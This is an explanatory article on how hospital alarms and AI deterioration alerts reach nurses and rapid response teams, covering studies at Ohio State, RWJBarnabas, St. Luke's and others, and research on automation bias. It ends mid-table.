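According to Ohio State Health & Discovery, staff, patients and machines can all trigger alerts on nurses' phones, and these usually sound the same. A nurse changing a dressing has to stop and look at the screen to tell a request for water from a cardiac arrest. If a bed sensor gives many false alerts, she may respond more slowly to all alerts, including a call from a patient with chest pain. Turning down the phone's volume because of one device also makes every other alert quieter.

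Ohio State University tried giving alerts different sounds. Hansen, Patterson and colleagues compared nurses' response times at four hospitals over the 15 months before the change and the 25 months after it in *Perceptually Discriminating the Highest Priority Alarms Reduces Response Time* (2021). Emergency alarms, which a clinician triggers by hand, got a recorded voice. Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2021) adds that a distinctive tone played with the voice, that patients' requests sounded like a futuristic telephone, and that machine alarms shared a separate sound. For some machine alarms, the researchers also delayed the first notification and the escalation by 20 seconds so that a nurse already in the room could deal with the problem before her phone rang.

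| Hospital | Emergency response before | Emergency response after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 26.9 seconds | 22.3 seconds | 17% |
| Cardiac | 127.1 seconds | 52.4 seconds | 59% |
| Cancer | 18.0 seconds | 15.4 seconds | 15% |

The university summarized the result as a 15% to 59% improvement in response times. In seconds, the improvement was large only at the cardiac hospital, where responses had taken more than two minutes, and was less than five seconds at the other two hospitals. Patterson described the change as a way to save lives, but the study measured response times and did not report whether more patients survived.

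The number of automatic alarms fell by 25%, but nurses took longer to respond to the three automatic cardiac alarms that the researchers examined. The built-in delay may explain some of the increase, depending on when the researchers started timing each response. Having fewer alarms did not make nurses respond faster to every type of alarm, contrary to what a simple account of alarm fatigue would predict.

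The researchers changed the sounds and reduced the number of alarms at the same time, so it is hard to say which change helped. In the press release, Patterson credited the smaller number of alarms, while the published paper attributes the improvement to the distinct sounds. The paper's explanation fits the results better, because the alarms with a voice improved and the machine alarms that the researchers delayed did not. Other changes at the hospitals over those 40 months could also have contributed. A fall-risk alert also comes from a machine, and the study gives no reason to expect that nurses would answer it faster.

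*Use of Notification and Communication Technology (Call Light Systems) in Nursing Homes* describes shared screens that could show only one call at a time. On some, a second room number did not appear until staff had resolved the first call. On others, the newest call covered the one before it. Staff couldn't see how many residents were waiting or whether anyone had helped them, and calls from bathrooms, which are often more urgent, looked the same as calls from bedrooms. On a display like this, a false bed-exit alert could hide a call from someone who has fallen in the bathroom, though hospital equipment may be better.

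Nurses do see advantages in getting everything on one phone. In *Implementation and experience of an innovative smart patient care system*, 15 of 25 nurses on a ward agreed that immediate communication by phone was helpful, and 4 disagreed. They were more lukewarm about the ward's bed-exit alerts, with 13 finding them helpful, 10 neutral and 2 disagreeing.

### Clearing a call without seeing the patient

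When a nurse accepts an alarm on her phone, the bedside monitor may go silent or keep sounding. The IEC standard permits acceptance to silence the alarm and permits the original device to receive the nurse's response, but it requires neither. A nurse who changes hospitals could therefore find that an identical button works differently.

If the monitor keeps sounding, the nurse may arrive to a noisy room and an anxious patient, but a colleague walking past can hear that something is wrong, which they couldn't if it went silent. The standard lets the hospital restrict which alarm controls work remotely, and the system must prevent clinical staff from changing that restriction.

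*Augmenting Critical Care Patient Monitoring Using Wearable Technology* describes an experimental smartwatch with a button that remotely silences the patient's monitor. The watch also shows the patient's vital signs and marks alarms that someone has silenced, so the nurse has some information before deciding whether to silence an alarm.

Staff can silence an alarm without checking the patient. *John Follon*, an English coroner's report from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, describes the death of Mr. Follon, a patient in a coronary care unit whose heart monitor transmitted to the nurses' station. At 06:57 on November 21, 2022, one of the monitor's leads came off and an alarm went off at the station. A staff member acknowledged and silenced it at 07:04, but the evidence suggested that this person did not check on him. Someone last spoke to him at about 07:30, and at 08:45 staff found him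 in cardiac arrest. He died at 09:06.

The coroner could not establish when or why his heart had stopped, because nothing had monitored it since the lead came off. It is therefore impossible to say whether a visit at 07:04 would have saved him. But staff could have reattached the lead during a visit, and the monitor might then have raised an alarm when his heart stopped. Whoever spoke to him at 07:30 could also have noticed the loose lead, but the alarm was silent by then.

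A hospital can make this less likely by requiring staff to clear certain alerts with a button in the patient's room. Staff would then have to walk to the room for every false alert, so the rule suits alerts that are rare or dangerous to miss. A disconnected heart monitor seems a good candidate, because the patient has no monitoring until somebody goes to the bed.

### Rules the nurse did not write

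Jacques gives an alarm management team the job of deciding which alarms the middleware sends. Her example is a hospital that sends abnormal heart rhythms and cardiac arrest calls to phones but no technical alarms. This would spare nurses many interruptions, but an alarm like Mr. Follon's would never reach a phone, and anyone away from the nurses' station wouldn't know about it.

The rules also determine what the nurse reads. If a patient's heart rate is 224 and the upper limit is 200, one system might display "HR > 200" and another "HR = 224" with the breathing rate and oxygen saturation. With the first message, she can't tell a rate of 201 from a rate of 224. She has less information to decide whether to override the alert and finish what she is doing, and she may walk to the room just to read the heart rate.

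A nurse who doesn't know that a rule is suppressing an alert may assume from the silence that the patient is well. Hospitals could publish each ward's rules in plain language and let nurses see a log of the alerts that the middleware suppressed. A nurse who finds a patient in trouble could then check whether the monitor had already generated an alert.

Mistakes in the rules can also be dangerous. PPAHS's *ECRI's Top Ten Technology Hazards 2018* (2017) reports that ECRI ranked missed alarms from badly configured relay systems fourth on its list, because such errors can delay alarms or prevent their delivery. In a review of reported incidents described in PSQH's *Sound the Alarm*, ECRI found misunderstandings about who was supposed to respond. Middleware can itself cause this confusion. Jacques notes that hospitals may record which nurse has which patient in several programs, and if one is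 out of date, the alert may go to somebody who has gone home.

AAMI published Jacques's article but did not adopt it as official advice. She mainly warns that sending alarms to phones doesn't reduce alarm fatigue unless the hospital also limits which alarms it sends. Otherwise a nurse will hear the same alarm at the bedside, at the station and on the phone.

### When the link fails

If the system doesn't have to report a failed connection, a broken alarm network can leave a ward as quiet as it would be if all the patients were stable.

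*Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems* (Dziadzko, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) describes a small trial at the Mayo Clinic that randomly sent 48 sepsis alerts to intensive care clinicians by pager, through the electronic record or to their own smartphones and tablets. Technical failures in the smartphone group spoiled the main comparison. Clinicians took a median of 102 minutes to acknowledge urgent alerts sent by pager and 169 minutes for those sent through the record. They may already have been treating some of these patients, but a hospital that wanted to give antibiotics within an hour could not have relied on either route.

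When a failed link makes silenced bedside monitors sound again, the standard lets staff silence them a second time and doesn't require any further sound while the link is down. A nurse who hears a bedside alarm that normally goes to her phone might silence it out of habit, leaving the patient with no audible alarm anywhere. The hospital could require someone to stay within sight of the monitors until the link is working.

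Patients can also be harmed when no system relays alarms to staff. ECRI's *COVID 19 Alert H0625* reports that in 2020, at a hospital with many ventilated Covid-19 patients in isolation rooms, a patient came to harm after staff did not hear the ventilator alarms. ECRI blamed the lack of a system to send the alarms to staff outside the room, but acknowledged that middleware can be expensive. In TechNation, ECRI suggests connecting ventilator alarms to nurse-call or monitoring systems, but warns that each option has limitations. In its experience, hospitals get the best responses when they assign respiratory therapists to one area rather than several.

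McFarlane and colleagues argue that, for the patient, a correct alarm that no clinician notices is no better than one that never sounded. They also point out that many hospitals can't afford to staff their central monitoring screens all the time, and that nurses elsewhere on the ward usually can't see the screens. A hospital that relies on phones could send each one a test alert at the start of every shift and ask the nurse to accept it. This would reveal a broken link or an outdated staff list before a real alert had to get through, though it would not detect a failure later in the shift.

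Even a reliably delivered alert needs someone free to respond. Patient Safety Learning quotes a 2021 coroner's report on Hazel Wiltshire, a hospital patient who sometimes phoned her family and asked them to call the ward because nobody was responding to her call bell. The coroner found that the ward didn't have enough staff for patients who needed so much care. Escalating her calls to another nurse would not have helped much if that nurse was equally busy.

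### Simulations of alarm delivery

Segall, Joines and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Remote Cardiac Monitoring System Design on Response Time*, compared ways of relaying alerts by simulating dangerous heart rhythms, since causing real cardiac arrests would be unethical. They ran the simulations in two units at each of three hospitals. Technicians at central stations watched patients' heart signals and had to alert a first responder, usually a nurse. The researchers ran 62 simulations to time the technicians and 128 to time the response on the units.

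They found faster responses where technicians went through an intermediary than where they contacted the nurse directly. This is surprising because an extra step can add delay. The reason may be that an intermediary on the ward knows which nurse is free, while a technician far away knows only which one is assigned. Responses were also faster in units with the central station on site and slower when nurses felt their workload was heavier, but nurses' experience made no difference.

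The hospitals also differed in other ways, and Segall and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate the effects. Their result gives hospitals a reason to test an intermediary, but it doesn't prove that every hospital needs one. It is evidence against assuming that the most direct route is always the quickest, and an alert that goes to the charge nurse first might do better than the invented timeline suggests.

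McFarlane and colleagues tested the smartwatch in a simulated 20-bed ward. Sixteen nurses worked in groups of four, with each nurse caring for five simulated patients, and every nurse worked both with and without the watch. The median response time to important alarms was 8.12 minutes without it and 3.27 minutes with it. The watch made each alarm easier to assess by letting the nurse see its cause and the patient's vital signs without walking to the room. The researchers did not try to reduce the number of alarms.

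That is encouraging, because a nurse with more information can dismiss a false alarm for a good reason. But the study included only 16 nurses, and people in a simulation may pay more attention to a new device than they would after a year of using it. McFarlane also worked at Philips, which sells patient monitors. The study compared having the watch with having no watch, so it can't show whether a watch works better than a phone displaying the same information.

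McLoone, McNamara and Jennings (2023), in *Observing sources of system resilience using in situ alarm simulations*, staged alarms for dangerously low oxygen in children's wards. They identified teamwork and notification on a second device as among the things that helped staff respond despite alarm fatigue. A colleague who hears an unanswered alarm can serve the same purpose as escalation software.

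### Fall alerts at Emory

Health Data Management's *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals* (2026) reported in November that Emory Healthcare, a hospital system in Georgia, had tried VirtuSense's fall-risk alert system in one unit and then introduced it at five more hospitals. The system uses lidar, which measures distances with laser light, instead of an ordinary camera. VirtuSense's founder, Deepak Gaddipati, estimates that it can detect signs that some patients are about to get up 30 to 60 seconds before they do.

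Emory's own nursing and digital teams evaluated the pilot and found that falls and falls with injury both decreased. The article gives no figures for either. According to the article, the improvement could have come from the sensor or from the way nurses reorganized their work around it. A single unit has few falls, so the decrease could also have happened by chance. If Emory picked the unit because it had recently had many falls, the number would probably have dropped somewhat anyway.

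To find out what the alerts contribute, Emory would also need to record how often a nurse arrived before the patient stood up. If falls decreased but nurses still arrived late, something else must have helped. It might be the device's message to the patient that "help is on the way," which may persuade the patient to stay in bed. But the device gives this message as it alerts staff, whether or not a nurse has accepted the alert, and a patient who then waits two minutes may not believe it the next time.

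Nurses also need a way to pause the alerts, since a sensor that predicts when a patient will get up could go off whenever a nurse helps him to the bathroom. The article doesn't describe how Emory's nurses do this. As with bedside monitors, a pause that ends automatically is safer than an off switch. But a fixed length is hard to choose, because the patient may be back in bed after three minutes or spend an hour in a chair. The sensor could instead resume alerts when it detects that he is lying down again, and remind the nurse if that takes unusually long.

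Gaddipati described a related problem at clinics that used the company's fall-risk assessment, where people asked who should discuss the result with the patient and who would be responsible if no one acted on it. A hospital that buys fall alerts has to answer the same questions before it starts sending them to phones.

### Oxevision on English psychiatric wards

Oxevision monitors patients in their rooms on psychiatric wards. BBC News' *Inquiry 'extremely dissatisfied' with health trust* describes it as a system of infrared sensors and cameras meant to help staff keep patients safe in bedrooms and bathrooms. Its manufacturer, Oxehealth, changed its name to LIO in August 2025, according to NSUN, a network of mental health service users that is critical of the technology.

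Much of the public evidence about Oxevision comes from the Lampard Inquiry, which is investigating more than 2,000 deaths among patients of mental health services in Essex between 2000 and 2023. The inquiry's *Transcript of Hearing 14 October 2025* (2025) records that the Essex Partnership trust, which runs these services, introduced Oxevision in 2020. Most of the period under investigation therefore came before the trust had the system.

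Zephan Trent, an executive director of the trust, told the inquiry that Oxevision could be misused and that staff training had improved, as BBC News' *Trust admits 'possible' misuse of monitoring system* reports. The inquiry also heard that half of NHS trusts use Oxevision. Laura Cozens gave evidence for the manufacturer, according to BBC News' *Grave concerns over patient safety system in mental health units*.

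Pharmacy Business went further, reporting that the inquiry had linked ignored alerts to patients' deaths. This claim warrants caution because testimony at a hearing is not a finding, and the inquiry is not due to publish its report until 2028, according to Patient Safety Learning. Pharmacy Business also reported that the trust admitted the system may have been misused, whereas the BBC reported that Trent accepted only that it could be misused.

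The Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026) explains that, to compare hospitals, the inquiry asked several other trusts in February 2026 how they use Oxevision now and how they used it in the past. Representatives of two of them later testified. If wards with the same cameras but different rules had different problems, the rules would be a likelier cause than the technology. Changes at the Essex trust complicate the comparison. The trust told the inquiry about "very substantial changes" in how it uses the system so soon before a hearing that the lawyers had less than three working days to study them. Hudson's *Next stage of inquiry into Essex mental health deaths* (2026) reported that the July 2026 hearings could lead to interim recommendations.

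A camera alert that staff can clear on a screen outside the room carries the same risk as the alarm at Mr. Follon's nurses' station. Seeing the patient in bed makes the decision to clear the alert look better informed, but a brief look at a screen is a poor way to tell whether the patient is unwell or in distress. For each death, the inquiry would have to establish whether an alert occurred, who cleared it, and whether anyone went to the room. A log that recorded only the time of clearing would provide just part of this information.

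Turning off a bedroom camera, unlike clearing a single alert, stops all of the camera's alerts. A patient may object to the camera while staff are worried about his safety. If they turn it off to respect his privacy, they then have to check on him in person as often as his risk requires. The ward's policy needs to state who can decide to turn the camera off, including at night, and how the next shift will learn that it is off.

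## Alerts that call the emergency team without asking the nurse

When an alert goes to a nurse's phone, the nurse decides how to respond. Some hospitals skip that step and have the software alert the rapid response team directly.

Several of these alerts use the Epic Deterioration Index, which comes with the same record software as Epic's sepsis model. The Hospitalist calls it the most frequently used early warning system of its kind. It gives each inpatient a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of needing the rapid response team, moving to intensive care, having a cardiac arrest or dying. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes the version used by RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group. This version calculates the score from 31 entries in the record, including vital signs, laboratory results, nurses' assessments and the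 patient's age, and updates it every 15 minutes. Like the first sepsis model, the index adds up weighted entries.

The index predicts emergency team calls, among other things. If a hospital lets the software make those calls and then counts them as deteriorations when it measures accuracy, every alert that brings the team will look correct, even if the patient was fine.

### Showing the score to nurses and doctors

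*Implementation of Passive Deterioration Index Alerts in an Intermediate Care Unit* (2025) reports on a study from Minnesota. To avoid alert fatigue, the hospital displayed the deterioration index as colored icons in the patient list of a 30-bed unit instead of using pop-ups. When an icon signaled an alert, the charge nurse was supposed to examine the patient and call for help if necessary.

In 18.6% of cases, charge nurses documented that they had seen the alert. The researchers compared 156 high-risk patients from the 111 days before the change with 145 from the 111 days after it, and found no significant difference in deaths, transfers to intensive care or length of stay. With about 16 deaths in the first group and 19 in the second, the study could have detected only a very large effect on mortality.

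The alerts also came late. Doctors had typically acted about eight hours (469 minutes) before the alert in the first period and about six hours (359 minutes) before it in the second. Most of the nurses wanted pop-ups and a more prominent display, which might have made them respond more often but wouldn't have made the alerts earlier. An automatic call at the same threshold would often have sent the team to patients whose doctors were already treating them. That may be less true on an ordinary ward, where staff see each patient less often than in intermediate care.

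At Stanford, the alert went to nurses and physicians together, and the hospital gave them a shared procedure for responding. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues studied 9,938 patients on four general medical units in 2021 and 2022 (*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, 2024). They used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients whose scores were just high enough to trigger an alert with patients whose scores fell just short of the threshold, in this case 65. The two groups are much alike except for the alert, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the alert and the response to it.

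The share of patients who needed the rapid response team, moved to intensive care or had a cardiac arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alert. This is fairly strong evidence for patients near the threshold, but it provides little information about a patient with a score of 85, whose nurse and doctor may not need software to recognize that something is wrong.

Stanford counted emergency team calls as a bad outcome because they meant a patient had gotten worse, whereas the RWJBarnabas program was meant to increase them.

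### Automatic calls at RWJBarnabas

RWJBarnabas tested the index at its main hospital from May 2023 and at three more hospitals later that year, then introduced it across the group in March 2024. Becker's Hospital Review reports that a committee first adjusted the alerts because they were too sensitive. The committee decided to alert the rapid response team rather than the bedside nurse or attending physician, to reduce administrative work and avoid delay. When a patient's score reaches about 60, the team members get a text message with the main reason for the alert.

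The results appeared in *NEJM AI* in July 2026, in a study by Nahass, Hanna and colleagues of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. They compared patients before and after the hospitals introduced the system. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) summarizes the findings:

| High-risk patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| Hospital stays with a rapid response activation | 25.3% | 37.5% |

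At those rates, the team was activated in somewhere between 5,900 and 8,700 stays over the whole study, if each patient had one stay.

The improvement in mortality is large, but some of it came from differences between the two groups of patients. The unadjusted odds of death fell by about 24%, and the reduction was 18% after the researchers adjusted for risk. Starting from a mortality of 23.1%, an 18% reduction in the odds corresponds to a fall of roughly 3.3 percentage points rather than 4.5. (Pennic reports it as an 18% cut in mortality, but when deaths are this common, the odds fall by more than the death rate does.)

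The additional team visits seem too few to explain even 3.3 points. About 12 more of every 100 high-risk stays had an activation, so more than one in four of those additional activations would have had to save a life. Earlier visits to patients whom the team would have seen anyway could account for part of the benefit, but other changes probably helped too. The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic notifications. Stephen O'Mahony, the senior author, said the benefit came from "the partnership around the algorithm" and not from the algorithm alone.

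Any of several other changes at the hospitals could also have reduced mortality. RWJBarnabas was still moving its hospitals to Epic's record software and expected to finish in October 2024. AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*, a news item from an organization of nurse leaders, mentions a new sepsis alert and a new process for reviewing deaths.

The way the study selected patients may also have biased its results. It included people with high scores, and the scores depend on what staff record. If nurses took vital signs more often after their training, the software would have had more chances to detect a briefly high score in a patient who was not very ill. Including such patients would lower the death rate without saving anyone. The selection method could also hide a benefit of the program, because patients whom staff treated early enough might never reach a score of 60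 and so would not be counted.

Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. Pennic takes this as proof that early visits prevent unnecessary transfers. That may be true, but the result would be the same if many of the additional visits were to patients who needed neither the team nor intensive care.

### St. Luke's and its remote center

At St. Luke's University Health Network, which has 16 campuses in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, the software's alerts in many cases go to a nurse before they reach the emergency team. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *St. Luke’s Health Network uses AI tool to reduce cardiac arrests* reports that a score above 60 sends an alert to a remote center, where a nurse watches the status of all patients on three screens. If a patient is deteriorating quickly, alerts can also go straight to the patient's care team or the rapid response team.

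According to St. Luke's, cardiac arrests fell by 34% between 2022 and 2024, and emergency transfers to intensive care by 12%. Survival after a cardiac arrest rose from 24% to 36%. These are the network's own figures, without a control group, so it is unclear how much of the change would have happened anyway, especially since hospitals were still recovering from the pandemic in 2022.

The 34% fall in cardiac arrests and the rise in survival after an arrest from 24% to 36% may describe the same change. Suppose the hospitals had 100 arrests in the first period, and 24 patients survived. In the second period there would be 66 arrests, and 36% of 66 is again about 24 survivors. Deaths after an arrest would have fallen from 76 to 42.

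Many of those 34 patients may have lived because someone treated them before their hearts stopped. Others may have died without being counted as cardiac arrests. A critical care doctor who visits a very ill patient earlier may discuss whether the patient wants resuscitation, and a patient who declines it usually isn't counted as a cardiac arrest. That happened to some extent in a British study of automatic notifications, in which the number of patients with orders not to attempt resuscitation rose from 99 to 135 (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017, *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*). Sparing a dying patient an unwanted resuscitation is a benefit, but it is different from saving a life. St. Luke's could settle the matter by publishing total deaths alongside arrests.

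### Studies with a comparison group

At The Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, researchers ran a prediction model on four units and sent its alerts to staff for one group of patients. For the comparison group, they hid the alerts, and the rapid response team came if patients met the usual criteria. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* reports that, among 2,740 patients, those whose alerts reached staff were 43% more likely to have their care escalated. They were also more likely to get drugs that support the heart and circulation, and significantly less likely to die within 30 days.

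Both groups were in the hospital during the same study, so a general improvement in care over time is a less likely explanation than at RWJBarnabas or St. Luke's. But the researchers did not assign patients or units at random, and with only four units, one good team of nurses could have affected the results. The pandemic also ended the study early.

CONCERN, which bases its score on how nurses check on their patients, has better evidence. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, randomly assigned hospital units to use the score or continue as usual. According to NEJM Journal Watch, in-hospital mortality across 74 units and about 60,000 admissions was 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 admissions.

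Randomizing whole units makes sense here, because a nurse who sees scores for half of her patients might become more watchful with the other half. But it means the trial compared 74 units rather than 60,000 independent patients. There were probably around 450 deaths, or about six per unit, so a few units with unusually ill patients could have affected the size of the difference.

The strongest trial result for a deterioration alert comes from CONCERN, which showed its score to the patient's care team and let them decide how to respond.

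*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2021) reports a randomized trial of another alert, in about 6,000 patients with a sudden decline in kidney function at six American hospitals. Doctors received a pop-up about the injury for half of the patients. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the patients with an alert had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of the others. But at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of the patients with an alert died, compared with 8.6% of those without one.

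Nobody has established why the death rates differed. Doctors who received an alert changed some of their care, but those changes did not appear to account for the deaths. The two hospitals treated only about one in eight of the trial's patients, and researchers who look at enough subgroups will eventually find a large difference by chance. Still, dismissing a difference of seven percentage points in deaths would be unwise.

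The kidney alert was based on a simple blood test, was usually right about the injury, and left every decision to the doctor. If even such an alert might harm patients in some hospitals, software that sends a team to the bedside needs to be tested at least as carefully. A hospital that had introduced the kidney alert for all patients, as St. Luke's did with its index, would have had no group without the alert for comparison and might never have suspected a problem.

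### The case for skipping the nurse

When a hospital relies on staff to call the team, a patient gets help only if someone recognizes the danger and acts on it. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* attributes most failures of rapid response systems to these steps. *Incorporating a real-time automatic alerting system based on electronic medical records* describes a hospital where, if ward staff didn't call, the team had trouble finding patients who met the calling criteria.

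Some of these nurses will have missed the signs, and others will have seen them but hesitated to call. At three in the morning, a first-year nurse may have to wake a senior doctor who told her an hour earlier that the patient was fine. If she is wrong, she has wasted the team's time and may be criticized for it. An automatic call spares her that because she didn't make the decision. It also makes it harder for the senior doctor to talk her out of getting help.

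Two before-and-after studies fit this argument. In the study by Subbe and colleagues, notifications to the team rose from 405 to 524 after the hospital automated them, and deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263. Balshi, Al-Odat and colleagues (2022), in *Tele-Rapid Response Team (Tele-RRT)*, studied a Saudi hospital where nurses had calculated warning scores by hand and called the team themselves. After a wireless network began sending the vital signs and scores directly to the team, resuscitations fell from 3.8 to 2.3 per 1,000 patient-days. Both studies share the weakness of the one at RWJBarnabas, and neither can separate the effect of the automatic call from that of the more frequent or more accurate measurements that came with it.

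Automatic calls can also serve as a backup. If nurses would call the team for 70 of every 100 deteriorating patients, and software independently flags 60, nurses alone would miss 30 patients and the two together would miss 12. This benefit shrinks if nurses leave the calling to the software. If they called for only 40 patients, 24 would get no call, which is still fewer than 30 but twice as many as the hospital expected. In practice, the two together would miss more patients than these figures suggest, because both tend to catch the obvious cases.

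Nurses may call the emergency team less often when alerts do so automatically. *Incorporating a real-time automatic alerting system* found that automatic alerts partly replaced calls from ward doctors and screening by the team. This is harmless if the software detected deteriorating patients before staff could, but dangerous if staff have stopped looking for them.

### The case for asking her

Anna Stone, a nurse at St. Luke's Upper Bucks Campus, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that she had noticed a patient's heart rate was high. Before she could look at the chart and decide whether to call for help, a critical care doctor rushed in because the software had detected a drop in the patient's oxygen. Stone finds it reassuring that the software monitors her patients while she is out of the room.

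The doctor's quick arrival would matter a great deal if the patient was close to an emergency. But oxygen readings also drop when a sensor slips off a finger. A nurse at the bedside can put it back in a few seconds, while a critical care doctor has to leave another patient to discover that it slipped.

At RWJBarnabas, the share of high-risk stays with a team activation rose by nearly half. If the hospitals did not enlarge their teams to match, each team had less time for its other work. A rapid response team usually consists of a few people, often with duties elsewhere. If a false call has sent them to a stable patient, someone who stops breathing on another floor has to wait longer for their help.

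Accuracy therefore matters more for an automatic call than for a colored icon, and Epic's index isn't especially accurate. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six early warning scores at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. The index had an area under the curve of about 0.81, slightly below the 0.83 of the National Early Warning Score, which a nurse can calculate by hand from vital signs.

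The nurse may also have information that the software lacks. *The fifth vital sign* found that nurses' worry, which early warning scores usually leave out, predicts deterioration within 24 hours. This is mostly a reason to let nurses call the team when the score is low, but a lack of worry is informative too. When the score is 63 and an experienced nurse who has just examined the patient isn't worried, the team would want to know that before it sets off.

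After the study, Mount Sinai replaced the alerts on some units with daily visits by intensive care physicians to the 15 patients with the highest scores. This keeps the workload fixed, but when more than 15 patients have high scores, some get no visit. A patient who deteriorates an hour after the round may also wait until the next one, so the wards still need a way to call for help immediately.

### Cancelling a call, standing the team down and changing the threshold

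Whether anyone can stop an automatic call depends on who gets the alert first.

| Hospital | Who gets the alert first | Who can decide that the team needn't come |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | Charge nurse | Charge nurse, after examining the patient |
| Kaiser Permanente | Remote nurse | Remote nurse, after reading the chart |
| St. Luke's | Usually a remote nurse | Probably the remote nurse, except when the alert goes straight to the team |
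| RWJBarnabas | Rapid response team | The team |

*Cancelling* a call means stopping it before the team leaves. At RWJBarnabas, the alert doesn't go to the bedside nurse, and the published descriptions don't mention a cancel button for her. She could presumably phone the team if she knows it is coming. A hospital could alert her at the same time as the team and give her two minutes to cancel from a button in the patient's room, so that she would have to see the patient first. The team could set off in the meantime, so that the patient wouldn't wait any longer if she didn't respond. But a cancel button would bring back some of the pressure that automatic calls are meant to remove, because a senior doctor could tell a junior nurse to press it.

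*Standing the team down* means ending the response once a clinician has judged that the patient doesn't need it. The team at RWJBarnabas clearly has this power in some form. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) describes a system that "automatically activated" the team, but 62.5% of the high-risk stays after the change had no activation. In some of those, rules in the software had suppressed the message. In others, the team may have read the message and decided not to go. It would be useful to know how often the team decided this and what happened to those patients, because these overrides matter most in such a system.

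Rules that suppress repeat alerts make it riskier than it looks for the emergency team to stand down. RWJBarnabas blocks a new message if the patient has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours. If the team visits at noon and finds nothing wrong, the software won't call it back before six in the evening, however high the score climbs. A false sepsis alert in the morning could also block the call for a patient who starts to bleed internally in the afternoon. At Duke University's hospitals, the software recalculates the risk every 20 minutes but mutes all notifications about a patient for six hours after each one, according to DIHI, the university's institute for health innovation. Up to 18 new scores could therefore pass without a page.

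Such rules prevent many repeated calls that would soon exhaust the team. But the nurse needs to know that the software's calls are blocked, and until when. A hospital could also let a large further rise in the score trigger another call during the block. RWJBarnabas is now studying patients whose scores rise quickly, though it aims to find them before they reach the threshold.

*Changing the threshold for one patient* suits someone whose score is always high. A patient with advanced lung disease might have a score of 62 all week without feeling worse than usual. With a six-hour snooze, that could mean four pages a day about a condition the staff already know about. Raising this patient's threshold to 70 would stop those pages but still call the team if the score rose to that level. RWJBarnabas already makes a cruder exception by blocking messages about patients who are in intensive care or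 receiving only comfort care, but its published rules don't include thresholds for individual patients.

The doctor responsible for the patient should probably raise the threshold together with the emergency team, because a nurse who raises it alone takes on the risk of every call that doesn't come. The change should expire after a day or so unless someone renews it. Otherwise it could be forgotten, as alarm limits on bedside monitors have been, and the emergency team might not be called when it is needed.

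Becker's Hospital Review reports that RWJBarnabas has written guidelines stating that AI should support physicians' assessments and decisions, not replace them. A nurse's judgment needs the same protection, so she should be able to tell the emergency team that a call looks false, and to call the team herself for a patient with a score of 20.

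## Experiments on clinicians who trust automated advice too much

A nurse may be allowed to call the emergency team for a patient with a low score, but she will only do so if she still forms her own view of the patient. Automation bias can stop her from forming one. Hospital records rarely show when this has happened, because there is no override to count when the nurse and the software are wrong about the same patient. Researchers therefore deliberately give clinicians wrong advice and observe how they respond.

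### Measuring both kinds of error

To measure errors of commission (following wrong advice) or omission (missing what the system didn't flag), researchers need a comparison group without the system, because people also make mistakes on their own. If 60% of doctors miss a problem that the software failed to flag, and 50% miss it with no software, automation bias accounts for the difference of ten percentage points.

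*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast imaging simulation, used a looser definition. It counted a trainee's answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. That count also includes mistakes the trainees would have made unaided.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both kinds of error against a condition with no alerts. They asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient's drug list contained one drug that was clearly dangerous for that patient. For some patients, the software correctly warned about this drug. For others, it missed the dangerous drug and falsely warned about a safe one. For the rest, it gave no warnings. The students always had a drug reference on the screen, and the researchers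 told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check.

| Software | Scenarios in which students missed the dangerous drug (omission) | Scenarios in which students withheld a safe drug (commission) |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The faulty software therefore added 28.7 percentage points to the errors of omission and 56.9 points to the errors of commission. Students missed about half of the dangerous drugs when they worked unaided, so the software accounts for only part of the 77.8% omission rate.

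The table also allows a rough estimate of how bad the alerts would have to be before students were better off without them. If the software fails to flag a share *m* of the dangerous drugs, students miss as many with it as without it when:

8.3% × (1 − *m*) + 77.8% × *m* = 49.1%

This gives an *m* of about 0.59. Software that flagged more than about 41% of the dangerous drugs would reduce the number that students missed, despite their automation bias. The first version of Epic's sepsis model flagged 33% of sepsis cases at Michigan, which is below that threshold. The comparison is loose, because doctors looking for sepsis may behave quite differently from students writing prescriptions, and people who have often seen a system fail may trust it less. The estimate also leaves out the safe drugs that students withheld. Still, it suggests that automation bias alone is not enough reason to turn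 a system off.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested specialists, who are more experienced than medical students. They asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to standard categories for how suspicious they looked. For each mammogram, the radiologists first saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

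| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
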